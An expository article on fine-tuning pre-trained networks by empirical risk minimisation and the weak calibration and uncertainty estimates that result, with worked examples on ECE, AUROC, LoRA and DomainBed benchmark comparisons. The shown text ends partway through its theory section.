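# Empirical risk minimisation as the default way to fine-tune pre-trained networks, and its weak uncertainty estimates

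## What fine-tuning by empirical risk minimisation does, and how its confidence is judged

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained on a large, general dataset, such as billions of words of web text or millions of photographs. This earlier stage, called pre-training, gives the network broadly useful internal representations, but not the specific skill that a hospital or a wildlife survey needs. Fine-tuning adds that skill using a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as patient notes labelled with the patient's later outcome, or photographs labelled with the species in them.

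Most practitioners fine-tune a pre-trained network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the average error on the labelled examples is small, and then keeping those weights. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as the default starting point for prediction tasks in computer vision and language processing. It also reports that fine-tuned networks predict better than networks trained from scratch, but that their probabilities can be poorly calibrated and they can fail to identify inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data.

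A network is poorly calibrated when its probabilities do not match how often it is right. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.99 to each of its diagnoses but be correct in only eight cases out of ten. This does harm when people act on the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated health care, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. If confidence is also high on the wrong diagnoses, the doctor never sees them. Exact definitions are needed to work out how much of the problem comes from ERM and how much from the data, the network or the way people test it.

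### Expected risk and empirical risk

Suppose that inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ arrive in pairs from some source, described by a probability distribution $P$. A function $f$ turns each input into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction is. The expected risk of $f$ is its average loss over everything that the source can produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

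If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected risk is simply the error rate on future cases. That is the quantity people want to be small, because they already know the answers for the cases in the training set. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has access to $P$. What people do have is $n$ labelled examples, and from these they can compute the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

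ERM chooses the function with the lowest empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presents minimising empirical risk in place of expected risk as a principle of induction. It assumes that the function with the lowest empirical risk will have an expected risk close to the lowest available. The paper notes that least squares and maximum likelihood, two long-established statistical methods, are both instances of ERM.

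The assumption needs some support, and part of it comes from where the examples originate. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, observe that there is no hope of finding a good solution if the training data bear no relation to the test data. The usual remedy is to assume that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution $P$ that will produce the test cases. An unrepresentative sample can still occur, but not with high probability. Theorists therefore ask for a guarantee of the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen function's expected risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best", and then work out how many examples the guarantee requires.

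The number of examples also has to be large relative to the flexibility of the candidate functions. Vapnik requires the gap between empirical and expected risk to shrink to zero for all the candidates at once, including whichever one fits the sample best. For two-class problems, he shows that with high probability the true error rate is below the training error rate plus a term that grows with $h/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $h$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of functions is. The extra term is negligible when $n/h$ is large, but when it is small, even a training error of zero does not guarantee a low true error rate. For a network with hundreds of millions of weights and a few thousand fine-tuning examples, $n/h$ is far too small for a useful guarantee, so the practical support for fine-tuning comes much more from tests on fresh data than from this bound.

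Another reason to test on fresh data is that the training loss after fitting is a biased estimate of the expected risk. The empirical risk is an unbiased estimate for a function fixed in advance, as the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) explains. But fitting selects a function because its average loss on the training examples is low, so that average understates the expected risk. Developers therefore hold back a validation set of labelled examples that take no part in the minimisation. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, recommend comparing the training error with the validation error to diagnose a model, and note that a single round of training only makes sense if the source of the data stays roughly the same over time.

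Some writers call the same practice "expected risk minimisation", after its aim rather than what it computes. Vapnik (2006) uses the phrase in a chapter title, *Methods of Expected-Risk Minimization*, in a book about estimation from empirical data. Papers on fine-tuning also blur the distinction in their notation. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) write the fine-tuning loss as an expectation over the data distribution, although any actual run averages over a training set. This looseness is usually harmless, but it matters more for uncertainty. A minimiser of the expected risk would have good probabilities across the whole distribution, but a minimiser of the empirical risk may not, because it has been fitted to only $n$ points of it.

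Even a perfect minimiser of expected risk would only perform well on average, and over one distribution. According to Holland and Tanabe, a good average can hide poor results on rare classes, rare but catastrophic errors, and failure once the distribution has changed. Some researchers therefore change the objective. In *Dual Risk Minimization*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) combine ERM with a term for worst-case risk when they fine-tune CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. They report that the out-of-distribution score on a benchmark of wildlife photographs from camera traps rose from 47.1 to 51.8. This score measures the quality of the predictions, so it does not show whether the probabilities improved too.

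### One fine-tuning run from start to finish

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a pre-trained network. For example, a developer who wants to sort camera-trap photographs into deer, foxes and badgers might download a network pre-trained on general images. The layers before the last one turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into one score per class. Since the pre-trained head was built for other classes, the developer replaces it with one that has three outputs and usually starts with small random weights.

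For a classification task, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, one can attach a new head to a language model in the same way. For a task in which the model writes its answer, one keeps the original language-model head, which produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that each token of the answer is treated as a separate classification problem.

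The scores that come out of the head are called logits. They can be any real numbers, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which turns $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0 for deer, fox and badger, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. If the animal is a deer, the loss on this photograph is about 0.41. If it is a badger, the loss is about 2.41. The loss would reach zero only if the true label had a probability of exactly one. The formula directly uses only the true label's probability and has no term for photographs outside the training set.

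Next comes the minimisation. The computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the average cross-entropy and its gradient (how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly), and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Most recipes add weight decay, a pull of every weight towards zero, which one can also read as a prior belief that the weights are small. In Vapnik's formulation the computer then minimises

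$$\hat R(w) + \gamma\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. A larger $\gamma$ amounts to searching a smaller set of functions. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and fine-tuning commonly takes only a handful.

A common way to decide when to stop training is to score the network on the validation set at intervals and keep the weights with the best score, but training for a fixed number of epochs is also normal. *CURA* (2026), a method for predicting clinical risks with language models, uses both. It trains a separate language model for each medical outcome, running 5 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ without early stopping. A later stage trains only new heads, for up to 50 epochs at $10^{-4}$, and stops according to the validation loss.

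The choice of validation score affects the selected model's probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network reached its lowest validation loss and its lowest validation error at different epochs. They trained the network from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a short fine-tuning run. Still, a developer who selects a model by accuracy considers only whether its answers are right, not the probabilities it assigns to them.

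At the end of fine-tuning, the developer keeps only one set of weights, which depends partly on chance because the new head started from random values and the batches came in a random order. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) defines a fine-tuning task as a pre-trained model, a dataset and a *stochastic* optimisation algorithm, and treats the result as a random outcome. Researchers usually account for this randomness by repeating the run. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), an early study of fine-tuned language models, averages its scores over five random restarts. That average describes the fine-tuning procedure, but the person who deploys the model gets only one of the five networks, and its output does not show where the other four would have disagreed.

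### Full fine-tuning, linear probing and LoRA

The gradient steps in the run above can update all the weights or only some. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, in both the pre-trained network and the new head. He et al. treat this as the standard form for language classifiers.

Linear probing trains only the head, using the unchanged pre-trained network to compute features, so it amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. It takes little compute, because the features can be computed once and stored, and it cannot damage what the network learned in pre-training. However, it also cannot improve the features if they miss something the task needs. *CURA* combines ordinary fine-tuning with head-only training. It fine-tunes a clinical language model for 5 epochs, then freezes the model's embeddings (the feature vectors) and trains a 32-head classifier on them with an objective meant to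 improve the uncertainty estimates.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, falls between the two. A large network consists mostly of weight matrices. The method's founding paper, *LoRA* (2021), starts from the hypothesis that the change a matrix needs during adaptation is simple, in the sense of having low rank. LoRA therefore leaves a pre-trained matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, untouched and adds a correction:

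$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The gradient steps change only $A$, $B$ and any new head. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The reduction can be greater over a whole network, because not every matrix has to be adapted. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports a 10,000-fold reduction in the number of trained weights.

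$A$ usually starts with small random entries and $B$ with zeros, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian extension of the method, explains. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the network initially computes exactly what it did before. During training, each layer adds the correction's output to the original matrix's output. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this family, writes this step for a batch of inputs $x$ as $xW_0^{T} + x(BA)^{T}$. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the finished network runs at the same speed as the original.

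All three methods minimise the same empirical risk with the same cross-entropy loss, but they can reach different sets of functions. Linear probing can reach only those that are linear in the old features, and LoRA only those within a low-rank correction of the old weights. Applying LoRA to every weight matrix, training the biases too and raising $r$ to the full rank of the matrices roughly recovers the range of full fine-tuning. A LoRA run is therefore normally an ERM run, and it also ends with a single set of weights.

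### Confidence and calibration

The softmax gives a probability for every class, and the largest of these is what researchers usually mean by the network's confidence:

$$\hat p = \max_k\, p_k$$

In the photograph example the answer is "deer" and the confidence is 0.67. Whether that number deserves the name of probability is a matter of counting. If a network gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, then about 80 of them should be right. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as this property at every level of confidence. With $\hat y$ for the network's answer and $y$ for the right one:

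$$\mathbb{P}(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Because confidence varies continuously, a test set rarely contains two answers with exactly the same value, and one cannot check the equation directly. The standard approach is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. Within each bin $B_m$ one compares the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

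$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

As an example, take a network that gives 100 answers, 60 of them with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.70.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

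The ECE is 0.07. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the network is overconfident. The ECE alone does not show this because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so an equally underconfident network would also get 0.07.

Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, chance differences between accuracy and confidence cannot cancel across bins, and a finite sample gives a positive ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the network above were perfectly calibrated at 0.95 and 0.70, a test with 100 answers would still show an ECE of about 0.04 on average. A measured value of 0.07 from so few answers is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Test sets with thousands of examples reduce this problem, but it returns in small subgroups. Errors can still cancel within a single bin, so the gap may vanish if half the bin's answers are too confident and half are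 not confident enough.

A second measure avoids bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, computed on test data. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The result holds for the expected risk. It does not guarantee correct probabilities from a flexible network that minimises an average over a few thousand examples, most of which it may come to classify perfectly. ERM can therefore leave a network miscalibrated even though it minimises a loss that rewards correct probabilities.

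### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the worked example, the network got 78 answers out of 100 right. A second network that gave the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.78, would have an ECE of zero, because all its answers would fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are equal. Its confidence would not help a doctor find the 22 wrong answers.

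For that purpose, wrong answers must have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table compares the original network, the same network with its two confidence levels corrected to 0.90 and 0.60, and the constant network. The NLL column assumes a task with two classes.

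| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 throughout | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Correcting the two confidence levels removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. Temperature scaling, a one-number correction of the logits after training, is meant to do roughly this. The constant network has the worst NLL of the three despite its perfect ECE, because NLL depends on ranking as well as calibration. A network can also rank its answers well but be very poorly calibrated. If it gave 0.99 to each of its 78 right answers and 0.98 to each of its 22 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1 and its ECE about 0.21.

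Selective prediction uses the confidence ranking to decide which answers to accept. The user sets a threshold, accepts the answers above it and passes the rest to a person or another system. With a threshold of 0.8, the original network would answer 60 of the 100 cases and get 6 of them wrong. Its error rate would be 10%, compared with 22% if it answered every case. No threshold can reduce the constant network's error rate below 22%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of cases accepted, and a smaller area under the curve means better selection.

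Calibration and ranking can also diverge in real networks. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several popular methods for reducing overconfidence and found that they often made confidence less useful for detecting errors. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, label smoothing lowered the AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9%. This method trains the network towards softened targets instead of a full probability of one for the true label. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, left the AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often only match average confidence to accuracy, which can bring the confidence of right and wrong answers closer together. They tested image classifiers, not fine-tuned language models, so the figures don't indicate how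 large the effect is after fine-tuning, but they do show why a better ECE doesn't prove that confidence is more useful.

For this reason, work on fine-tuned networks increasingly reports several measures. *UAT-LITE* (2026) alters a fine-tuned language model's attention at test time and reports results for ECE, behaviour under distribution shift and selective prediction. A result on one of these may not indicate how a method performs on the others.

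### Inputs unlike the fine-tuning data

The worked example assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the fine-tuning examples. Such inputs are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Different kinds of OOD input call for quite different behaviour from a network.

One kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, when camera traps move to a new forest, the backgrounds differ and more of the photographs are taken at night, but the correct label for a fox is still "fox". Because every input still belongs to one of the known classes, accuracy, calibration and ECE keep their meaning, and one can measure them on labelled examples from the new source.

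A network that is well calibrated on its old source of data may be poorly calibrated on a new one. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each photograph in a large group. Two thirds are daytime pictures, of which it gets 95% right, and one third are night pictures, of which it gets 50% right. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. In the new forest the proportions are reversed. The network is as accurate as before on each kind of picture, but its overall accuracy at confidence 0.80 falls to 65%. Its weights and the right answers are unchanged, but calibration also depends on the mix of inputs.

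For language models, researchers usually approximate covariate shift with pairs of datasets for the same task. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* uses three such pairs. In one, a model is fine-tuned on SNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on the same task with other kinds of text from MNLI. The training portion of the second dataset is not used. The approximation is imperfect because the teams that label the two datasets may apply somewhat different standards. Some of the measured loss of calibration may then come from a change in what counts as the right answer, which is not covariate shift and which no network could predict from the fine-tuning data.

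Calibration compares confidence with the chance of being right, so it does not suit inputs that belong to no known class, such as a photograph of a wolf or an empty car park given to the deer, fox and badger classifier. No available answer is right for these inputs. Counting every answer as an error would not help, because the only calibrated confidence would then be zero, and a softmax over three classes always gives its top answer at least one third. The network should instead give low confidence, or some other signal that sets these inputs apart. The natural test is again ranking, which measures how reliably the network gives lower confidence to unknown things than to known ones. Rudner and colleagues call this semantic shift detection and report it separately from calibration and selective prediction. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020)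 likewise reports separate scores for ECE, for detecting misclassified examples and for detecting OOD inputs.

He and colleagues include both situations in a single experiment. They fine-tune a language model to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The OOD test uses pairs of sentences from Twitter, which also either match in meaning or do not. For what the researchers call outliers, they use passages from Wikipedia, which are not pairs, so neither label fits them.

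Doing better in one of the two situations can mean doing worse in the other. A wildlife classifier that lowered its confidence on every unfamiliar-looking photograph would do well on wolves and car parks, but badly on the night pictures of foxes that it still gets right. Low confidence on those pictures is a calibration error, and it leads people to check correct answers unnecessarily.

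## Why it is the default: cost, tooling and benchmark results

ERM is the default partly because it takes less computation than deep ensembles or Bayesian versions of LoRA. It needs one training run and one forward pass (the computation that turns an input into probabilities) per prediction. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of $M$ separately trained networks, so it needs $M$ training runs and $M$ forward passes per prediction. Bayesian versions of LoRA usually train once, but they fit a distribution over possible corrections to the weights. For each prediction they commonly draw about ten samples from it, and each sample needs its own forward pass.

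| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per prediction | What the developer stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | One set of weights |
| ERM with temperature scaling | 1, then a fit of one number | 1 | One set of weights and one number |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ sets of weights |
| Ensemble of $M$ LoRA corrections | $M$ | $M$ | One network and $M$ small corrections |
| $M$ heads on a frozen network | $M$, of the head only | 1, plus $M$ heads | One network and $M$ heads |
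| Sampled Bayesian LoRA | 1 | About 10 | One network and a distribution over corrections |

Training happens once, but every prediction requires new forward passes. Running five passes instead of one would make little difference to a hospital that scores a few hundred patients a day, but a service that classifies millions of photographs a day would need roughly five times the hardware.

Storage is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Five rank-8 LoRA corrections to a square matrix with 4,096 rows add only about 2% to the numbers stored for that matrix. Several heads on a frozen network need almost no extra storage or computation, but they can differ only in how they use the same features. Temperature scaling also adds very little, since it fits a single number. The extra storage and computation are therefore a good reason to avoid a large ensemble, but they hardly justify skipping temperature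 scaling.

ERM does not always take the least compute to adapt a model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning and reinforcement learning alongside supervised fine-tuning. In-context learning puts the labelled examples into the prompt, so it needs no training run, but the longer prompt increases the compute needed for each forward pass.

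Software also makes ERM the easiest choice. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, a classification model computes the cross-entropy loss when the developer passes it labels, and the standard training loop minimises that loss. The companion library PEFT adds LoRA matrices without changing the loss. Transformers has long offered label smoothing, but its default value is zero, so a developer who changes nothing gets plain ERM. These defaults help explain why ERM is so common, but they are not evidence that it is a good method.

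### Maximum likelihood, weight decay and priors

ERM with cross-entropy also has a statistical justification, because it is maximum likelihood estimation. If a network with weights $w$ gives the label $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, the probability of all $n$ training labels is the product of the individual probabilities. The negative logarithm of that product is $n\hat R(w)$, so the weights with the lowest training loss are the ones that make the observed labels most probable.

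Weight decay brings in a prior. Suppose that, before seeing the data, one believes each weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) = n\hat R(w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the empirical risk plus $\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$, with $\gamma = 1/(2n\sigma^2)$. Minimising this sum gives the MAP estimate, the most probable setting of the weights. For example, with 5,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the implied prior has a standard deviation of 1.

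Few developers choose $\gamma$ because they hold that belief about the weights. If they double the dataset and leave $\gamma$ unchanged, they halve the variance of the prior without meaning to. The prior is also centred on zero, which is odd for full fine-tuning, since the pre-trained weights are the best available guide to where good weights lie. A zero-centred prior makes more sense for LoRA, where weight decay pulls $A$ and $B$ towards zero and so the whole network back towards its pre-trained state.

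The match with a MAP estimate is loose in practice. AdamW, a common optimiser, applies the decay separately from the gradient of the loss, so it does not exactly minimise the sum above. A run of a few epochs may also stop well short of the minimum. Many runs use no weight decay. For example, *ERM++* (2023), which proposes a better-tuned version of ERM, lists a default weight decay of 0 for DomainBed, a standard test suite for image classifiers. Without weight decay, the prior is flat and the MAP estimate is again the maximum likelihood estimate.

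Even an exact MAP estimate is only the peak of a distribution over weights and doesn't show how wide that distribution is. But the Bayesian framing allows other priors. Rudner and colleagues use one that favours weights whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the data.

The other theoretical argument for ERM is that it comes with guarantees when the test cases come from the training source. For large networks the bounds based on the size of the function set are too weak to help, but a test on held-out data gives a usable one. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate measured on $n$ fresh cases differs from the true error rate by at most

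$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 95% probability, measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of true accuracy for 1,000 test cases, and within 1.4 points for 10,000. However, this bound holds for any fixed classifier, however it was trained, so it supports held-out testing more than it supports ERM. It also fails if the test cases come from a different distribution than the data the classifier will be used on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) calls the assumption of a shared distribution untestable in every instance. The same paper helped establish ERM as the method to beat on unfamiliar data.

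### DomainBed

Researchers had by then spent a decade designing training methods for domain generalisation. In this setting, the developer has labelled data from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and wants a classifier that works on a domain it has never seen. ERM pools the data from all the domains, while the specialised methods try to use whatever stays the same from one domain to the next. CORAL, for example, matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. Papers regularly reported that such methods outperformed ERM, but the papers differed in their networks, datasets and tuning procedures.

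Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare fourteen algorithms, including ERM, under equal conditions on seven image datasets. They held out each domain of a dataset in turn, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the held-out one. On five of the datasets they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pre-trained on ImageNet. The other two datasets consist of altered handwritten digits. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for each algorithm and held-out domain. They repeated the entire study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 networks in all.

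They also compared ways of choosing among the 20 settings, because a developer has no labelled data from the new domain for tuning. When they chose by accuracy on validation data from the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets. CORAL did best, at 67.5%, and most of the other methods scored below ERM. Some earlier gains disappeared. The method RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but reached only 85.2% in DomainBed, where ERM scored 85.5%.

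When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by holding out one training domain at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. That 1.8-point gap is larger than their conclusion allows, which is that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. The digit datasets also shrink the average differences, because nearly all methods score the same on them under the first selection rule. On the five datasets that involve fine-tuning, CORAL's lead under that rule is about 1.3 points. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but three repetitions are too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

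Some of the near-ties arise because many of the specialised methods add a penalty to the ERM loss, and the random search can set that penalty close to zero, which makes the method behave like ERM.

A tie with ERM can also mean that every method failed. In the Colored MNIST digit dataset, colour predicts the label in the training domains but points to the wrong label in one of the held-out domains. In an earlier version of the study with nine algorithms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported that ERM got 10.0% right in that domain and the other eight got between 10.0% and 10.5%. Guessing would get about half right. The researchers also tried choosing the settings using data from the test domain, which a developer would not normally have. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain, then reached 65.2%, while ERM reached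 30.0%.

### A better network compared with a better algorithm

The choice of pre-trained network had a larger effect in DomainBed than the choice of algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five fine-tuning datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, followed this up with 100 pre-trained models and more than 120,000 hours of GPU time. They set their best results next to figures from DomainBed:

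| Dataset | Held-out domain | ERM, ResNet-50 | Best specialised algorithm, ResNet-50 | ERM, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome | Art | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | Clip art | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

The larger network is a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. Plain ERM on this network beat the best specialised algorithm on the ResNet-50 by 4.7 to 22.7 points, while the specialised algorithms gained at most two points over ERM on the same network.

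Each figure is for one held-out domain rather than an average over the dataset, so the small gaps between algorithms are unreliable. The PACS and OfficeHome figures match the 2020 version of DomainBed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints the published version's figures for PACS art, 84.7% for ERM and 88.3% for CORAL, so a gap of 1.0 point becomes 3.6. On the VLCS domain, the best algorithm in the 2020 version scored 78.4%, not 77.5%. But picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate an algorithm's advantage, and the winner changes with the dataset. It was MLDG on PACS art and Mixup on OfficeHome art, and a developer could not have known either in advance.

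The gains from the larger network are well above these discrepancies, so the finding about networks still holds. These gains have several causes mixed together, since the transformer differs from the ResNet-50 in design, size and pre-training data. The comparison also leaves open whether a specialised algorithm would improve the transformer further. For a developer with limited time, it suggests looking for a better pre-trained network before an alternative to ERM. Naganuma and colleagues found that accuracy on the training domains was a good guide for this search, provided that accuracy was high enough, so the search does not require labels from the new domain.

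### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that ERM is hard to beat on images. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls ERM's effectiveness a persistent puzzle and collects similar observations from other benchmarks. It argues for using information about each test case's domain to adapt the prediction. DomainBed does not use this information, so its results do not rule out a gain from doing so.

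*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) retested alternative objectives on smartphone motion data and found none significantly better than ERM. In one of its two settings, several were significantly worse, and the highest average gain, 0.8 points, came from *ERM++*, itself a form of ERM. The networks started from random weights, so the result is stronger evidence for ERM in general than for fine-tuning with ERM.

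ERM did worse in a larger re-test on data that combine several kinds of signal. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. They tried each method with its default setting and ten random ones, and used the training domains to choose among them. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a network trained on the test domain.

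| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions filmed in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Machine faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The gains over ERM are marginal for sentiment but not for kitchen actions or machine faults, although Dong and colleagues summarise them as marginal overall. The researchers also stress that no method is best on every task. The best one on kitchen actions falls slightly below ERM on machine faults. But a method called MOOSA has a higher mean accuracy than ERM on all four tasks, and also with every other combination of signals they tried for the two action datasets. It trains the network on extra exercises, such as predicting one signal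 from another, and balances the influence of the signals. Plain ERM has no term for that balance, which may be why it does worse here than on single images.

The machine-fault result is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because it comes from a small four-layer network with no reported pre-training. The kitchen networks did start from pre-trained weights, and seven of the eight specialised methods beat ERM on them. So ERM is a strong default for accuracy on image classification, but the evidence for it is weaker where a model has to combine several signals.

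### What accuracy rankings leave out

All of these comparisons rank methods by accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest probability. Multiplying the logits from the earlier photograph example (2, 1 and 0) by ten keeps the answer "deer" but raises its confidence from 0.67 to 0.99995. A network that did this on every photograph would keep its accuracy and its place in the DomainBed ranking, but its probabilities would be useless to anyone deciding which photographs to check by hand.

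Choosing settings by accuracy can make a network's probabilities less reliable. Naganuma and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved calibration but could reduce accuracy on datasets whose domains look very different from one another. A developer who tuned weight decay for accuracy on such data might well pick the worse-calibrated network. Dong and colleagues tested how well their networks could flag misclassified examples and inputs from unknown classes, and found that some of the methods that raised accuracy made the networks do worse on these tests.

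## Theory: what the training loss leaves undecided outside the training data

Unlike accuracy, the cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the network assigns to the true label, so minimising it could be enough to produce good probabilities. In theory, this works for inputs like those in the training data, provided that the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. But the loss does not constrain the probabilities for inputs that never occur in training.

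### Calibration where training inputs occur

Consider a single input whose true label is class $k$ with probability $q_k$. Among blurred photographs of a certain kind, for example, 80% might show a fox and 20% a badger. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, its expected loss on this input is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \log q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

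The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every class. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the true probabilities. For the blurred photographs, the expected loss is 0.50 if the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.80, 0.64 if it gives 0.95, and 0.93 if it gives 0.99. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. Squared error on the probabilities is also strictly proper.

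The expected risk averages this quantity over all inputs, weighting each by its density $P(x)$ in the training source:

$$R(f) = \int P(x)\,\Big[-\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log f_k(x)\Big]\,dx$$

Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for input $x$, and $f_k(x)$ the network's probability for it. If the network can represent any function, the risk is lowest when $f_k(x) = p(k \mid x)$ wherever training inputs occur. Such a network is calibrated on the training distribution, and ERM would find it with unlimited data.

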